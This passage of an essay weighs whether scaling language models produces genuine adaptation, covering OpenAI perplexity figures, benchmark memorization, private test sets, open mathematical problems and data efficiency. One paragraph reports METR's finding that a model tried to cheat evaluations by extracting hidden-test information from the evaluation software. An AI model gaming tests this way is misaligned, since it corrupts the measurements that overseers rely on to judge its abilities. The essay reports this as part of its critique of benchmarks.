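The formula also concerns the average loss on text like the training data. It has no term for novelty and does not predict which abilities appear at a given loss. Pachocki acknowledges that it was far from clear in advance what models could do at the levels OpenAI has reached.

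### OpenAI's figures for its base models

Pachocki published the log-perplexity, or average loss, of OpenAI's base models on data from OpenAI's internal codebase. A loss of L means that the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of e^(−L), assuming the usual natural logarithm.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
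|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because the data and the way of splitting it into tokens are different.

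Progress between these points was uneven, which complicates the case for scaling. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time, apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning and other training done after the base model was complete. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The record for those three years fits Chollet's view that the gains came from something other than a better-fitted base model.

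GPT-4o used a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from GPT-4, which may have hidden some improvement. If a model's total loss on a file is 100, the loss per token is 1.0 when the tokenizer splits the file into 100 tokens and 1.11 when it splits the file into 90, although the model predicts the file equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data.

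The steep improvement in 2026 does not show how much scale alone contributes either. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. Research that changes the method goes beyond scaling as defined here. Boaz Barak, also at OpenAI, summarises the process as using clever ideas to make the number smaller.

The figures also don't show that lower loss caused the mathematical results. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account but objects that everything about the models was improving at the same time. A better test would give two base models with different losses the same reasoning training and the same amount of time per problem. Microsoft has made a related comparison possible by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data with the same tokenizer, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If loss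 largely determines ability, the two models should do about equally well on new problems after similar further training.

Pachocki also points out that reasoning in writing greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. Perplexity therefore measures how well the curve fits and leaves out the adaptation that Chollet considers decisive.

### Whether benchmarks reward memorization

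Chollet argues that the benchmarks behind scaling laws reward memorization. This is a weak objection to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which describes a model's loss on text outside its training data. Remembering facts and phrases helps a model predict new text, but it cannot simply recite text it has never seen. The objection is stronger against the exams and coding tests that companies use to compare their models.

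SWE-bench Verified was the industry's standard test of software repair. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes OpenAI's audit of the test, published in February 2026. For certain tasks, every leading model tested could reproduce either the human-written repair or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a task's ID number alone. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training, and stopped reporting them.

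Private test sets prevent a model from reciting published answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares language models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October and said that 60% of it now used private questions or held-out answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The best model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46, although its developer had not yet released the parameters. The gap between the best open model and the leader had grown to 12 points, from 3 in the previous version of the index.

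IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, interprets the wider gap as a sign that private questions removed the inflation from scores tuned to public ones. The individual results do not clearly support this. The widest gaps it reports are on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi 37%, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi 34%. Neither test seems to be private, since neither is among the five that Artificial Analysis describes as private or held-out, and those five already account for exactly 60% of the index.

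DeepSeek's open model scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, slightly above Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. The new version also gave more weight to long practical tasks, where open models may be weaker.

Scores on private tests refute the idea that models only repeat answers they have seen. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, each requiring a change to open-source software, and a model scores zero on a task if it fails any essential check. A model could not score 28% by reciting published solutions. But the repositories are public, and a model that knows similar code well may need only local generalization to make a change.

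A private question can still test memory. AA-Omniscience, one of the private tests, consists of 3,000 knowledge questions. Its accuracy score and the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond together make up 15% of the index. Most of the remaining 85% is work such as writing software, automating business tasks or solving physics problems, which is harder to describe as a test of factual recall.

A model can get an inflated score even when the questions are private. According to Notes from the Circus, the research organisation METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if its attempts to cheat counted as failures, and tasks of more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. In some of those attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests from the evaluation software. This is a kind of adaptation, but it makes the score useless as a measure of the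 intended skill.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a smaller private test made up of interactive puzzle games, comes closer to testing Chollet's concern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its results with those from ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. This comparison is more informative than just keeping a test private, because it varies familiarity while the setting stays much the same. However, a single game is not enough to establish a general weakness.

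### Open mathematical problems

If nobody has solved a problem, its answer cannot be in the training data. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that they began solving them one after another when OpenAI switched to the base model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. This is a company's account of its own system. It does not include the number of problems the model failed to solve, so it gives no success rate.

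In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs verified in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so they should count as claims until mathematicians have checked them. A Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement is true. People still have to confirm that this statement matches the result stated in the manuscript, and that nobody had proved it before.

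An unsolved problem may not be novel in Chollet's sense. Some problems remain open because few people have tried them, and a standard technique from a neighbouring field may be enough to solve them. Pachocki himself remarks that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature could find many connections between fields that no single person would notice.

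Yet Chollet calls finding and using such a connection recombination, and he thinks people rely on it too. If a proof combines known techniques in a way nobody had tried, he cannot dismiss it as mere reuse without also dismissing much of human mathematics. Correct proofs of open problems are therefore strong evidence against his claim that language models are helpless on anything without a direct equivalent in their training data. They are weaker evidence about a frozen model that answers at once, because the systems that produced them reason at length before answering.

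Building a new theory would be harder to explain as a search among known techniques. thezvi mentions an OpenAI paper that may do this, but also a dispute about earlier work it should have cited. The dispute matters because if the main idea was already in an earlier paper, the model may have retrieved it, and the result would be closer to reuse than it first appears.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because a program can often check a proof. Formal proof belongs with code at the highest level of feedback in Zhao's ranking. Success in mathematics does not show that the same methods will work in subjects where nobody can quickly check an answer.

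### What counts as curve fitting

Chollet treats o3 as a break with the old paradigm because it adapts to each task at test time. On Pachocki's account, by contrast, reasoning models draw out what the base model had already learned. He says GPT-4 could already use chains of thought productively, which led OpenAI to develop the ability through further training. Defenders of scaling can add that a reasoning model is still a network trained by gradient descent, and that its parameters don't change while it is in use.

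Whether Chollet has moved the boundary depends on which feature he uses to draw it.

| System | Training only fits a dataset | Parameters frozen in use | Extra work on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that answers at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base model prompted to write out its steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning model | No, also reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Base model with test-time training | Yes | No | Yes |

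Chollet places reasoning models and test-time training outside the classic paradigm. Both differ from it by doing extra computation on the task at hand. His reason cannot be frozen parameters, because reasoning models have them, or the use of gradient descent to fit examples, because test-time training does that too. Distinguishing systems by this extra computation is clear and useful, but it makes his claim about how people use a model rather than about curve fitting. If fitting a curve to a new task's examples helps a model adapt, the failure to adapt cannot be inherent to curve fitting.

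He has not always drawn the boundary in the same place, as his treatment of a base model that writes out its steps shows. When discussing phrasing, he cites the improvement from "Please think step by step" as evidence that models do not understand what users ask, but he also lists the search for a chain of thought among the test-time adaptation methods that supply what deep learning was missing. Treating the same behaviour as both evidence of the problem and part of the solution needs some further explanation, such as a difference between a model that follows one line of thought and a system that searches through many.

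But he had recommended adding search and programs to deep learning long before o3, so he did not invent the new category merely to protect his claim. His 2025 chapter describes how a network trained on millions of successful attempts to write programs could learn to guess which programs to try next. Reinforcement learning on successful chains of thought resembles this proposal, with sentences in place of programs. He did not foresee how little separate machinery such a system would need. His template for a hybrid is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Engineers wrote AlphaGo's tree search, whereas a reasoning model learns much of its procedure for proposing and checking ideas through training.

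After o3 did badly on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet predicted in the chapter that solving it would require something beyond the test-time adaptation methods then in use. Reasoning models have since solved nearly all of it. Further development of the same methods was enough, unless the models' developers made some undisclosed change of a different kind.

Defenders of scaling also shift their definition of it. In 2020 they claimed that larger networks and more data would produce general intelligence with little change of method. By that definition, OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 was mostly not scaling, because the gains came from new kinds of training while the base model's loss hardly changed. If scaling instead means any approach that improves with more computing power, it includes reinforcement learning, long reasoning and even an exhaustive search through programs. The broader claim is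 much easier to defend, but it doesn't contradict Chollet, who recommends search himself.

Both sides could accept a test that fixes the training method and the amount of reasoning per task and varies only the size of the base model and its training data. If larger models then solved more unfamiliar tasks, scale would account for some of the adaptation. The companies able to run such a test on frontier models have not published one.

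### How much data learning takes

The claim that deep learning wastes data has held up better in these disputes than the claim that it cannot adapt. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, larger models alone would not remove the waste. The formula's predicted loss includes one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the training data grows. For Chinchilla, these add up to about 0.247, of which the data term is 0.163. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could match Chinchilla's loss with a data term of 0.247. It would still need about 320 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. By a common estimate, a child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13, so even the infinitely large model would need more than 2,000 times as much language.

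The comparison is rough, because children also see, touch and act, and they do not learn everything that Chinchilla did. The formula describes only one training method, and a better method would have different constants. But the formula suggests that developers would have to change the method, not just the model's size, for a model to learn from the amount of text a person encounters.

Chollet's example of inefficiency is less convincing. He says that a network would need tens of thousands or millions of launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts. But the people who landed rockets there drew on centuries of observation and experiment, and the first soft landing, in 1966, followed a string of failures. A language model trained on the same physics can also use it in a calculation. Chollet's comparison is unfair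 because his network starts with no prior knowledge, while people always have some.

Learning during training also differs from learning during use. GPT-6 Astra needed few moves on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that extensive training can produce a system that then learns quickly. Someone who just wants the system to handle a new task may care less about how much training it took than about how much experience it needs with that task.

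Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped establish the case for scaling, now thinks that scale alone is not enough. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, but with very large computers. He did not expect a hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything by itself, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but is less likely to do well in a later career than a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did well.

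Sutskever therefore agrees with much of Chollet's forecast but rejects his explanation for it. He expects researchers to find better ways of training neural networks, which would mean the inefficiency comes from current training methods, not from curve fitting itself. OpenAI's base models improved sharply in the year after the interview. Pachocki credits both research and computing power, so the improvement is compatible with Sutskever's view but does not show what computing power alone would have achieved.
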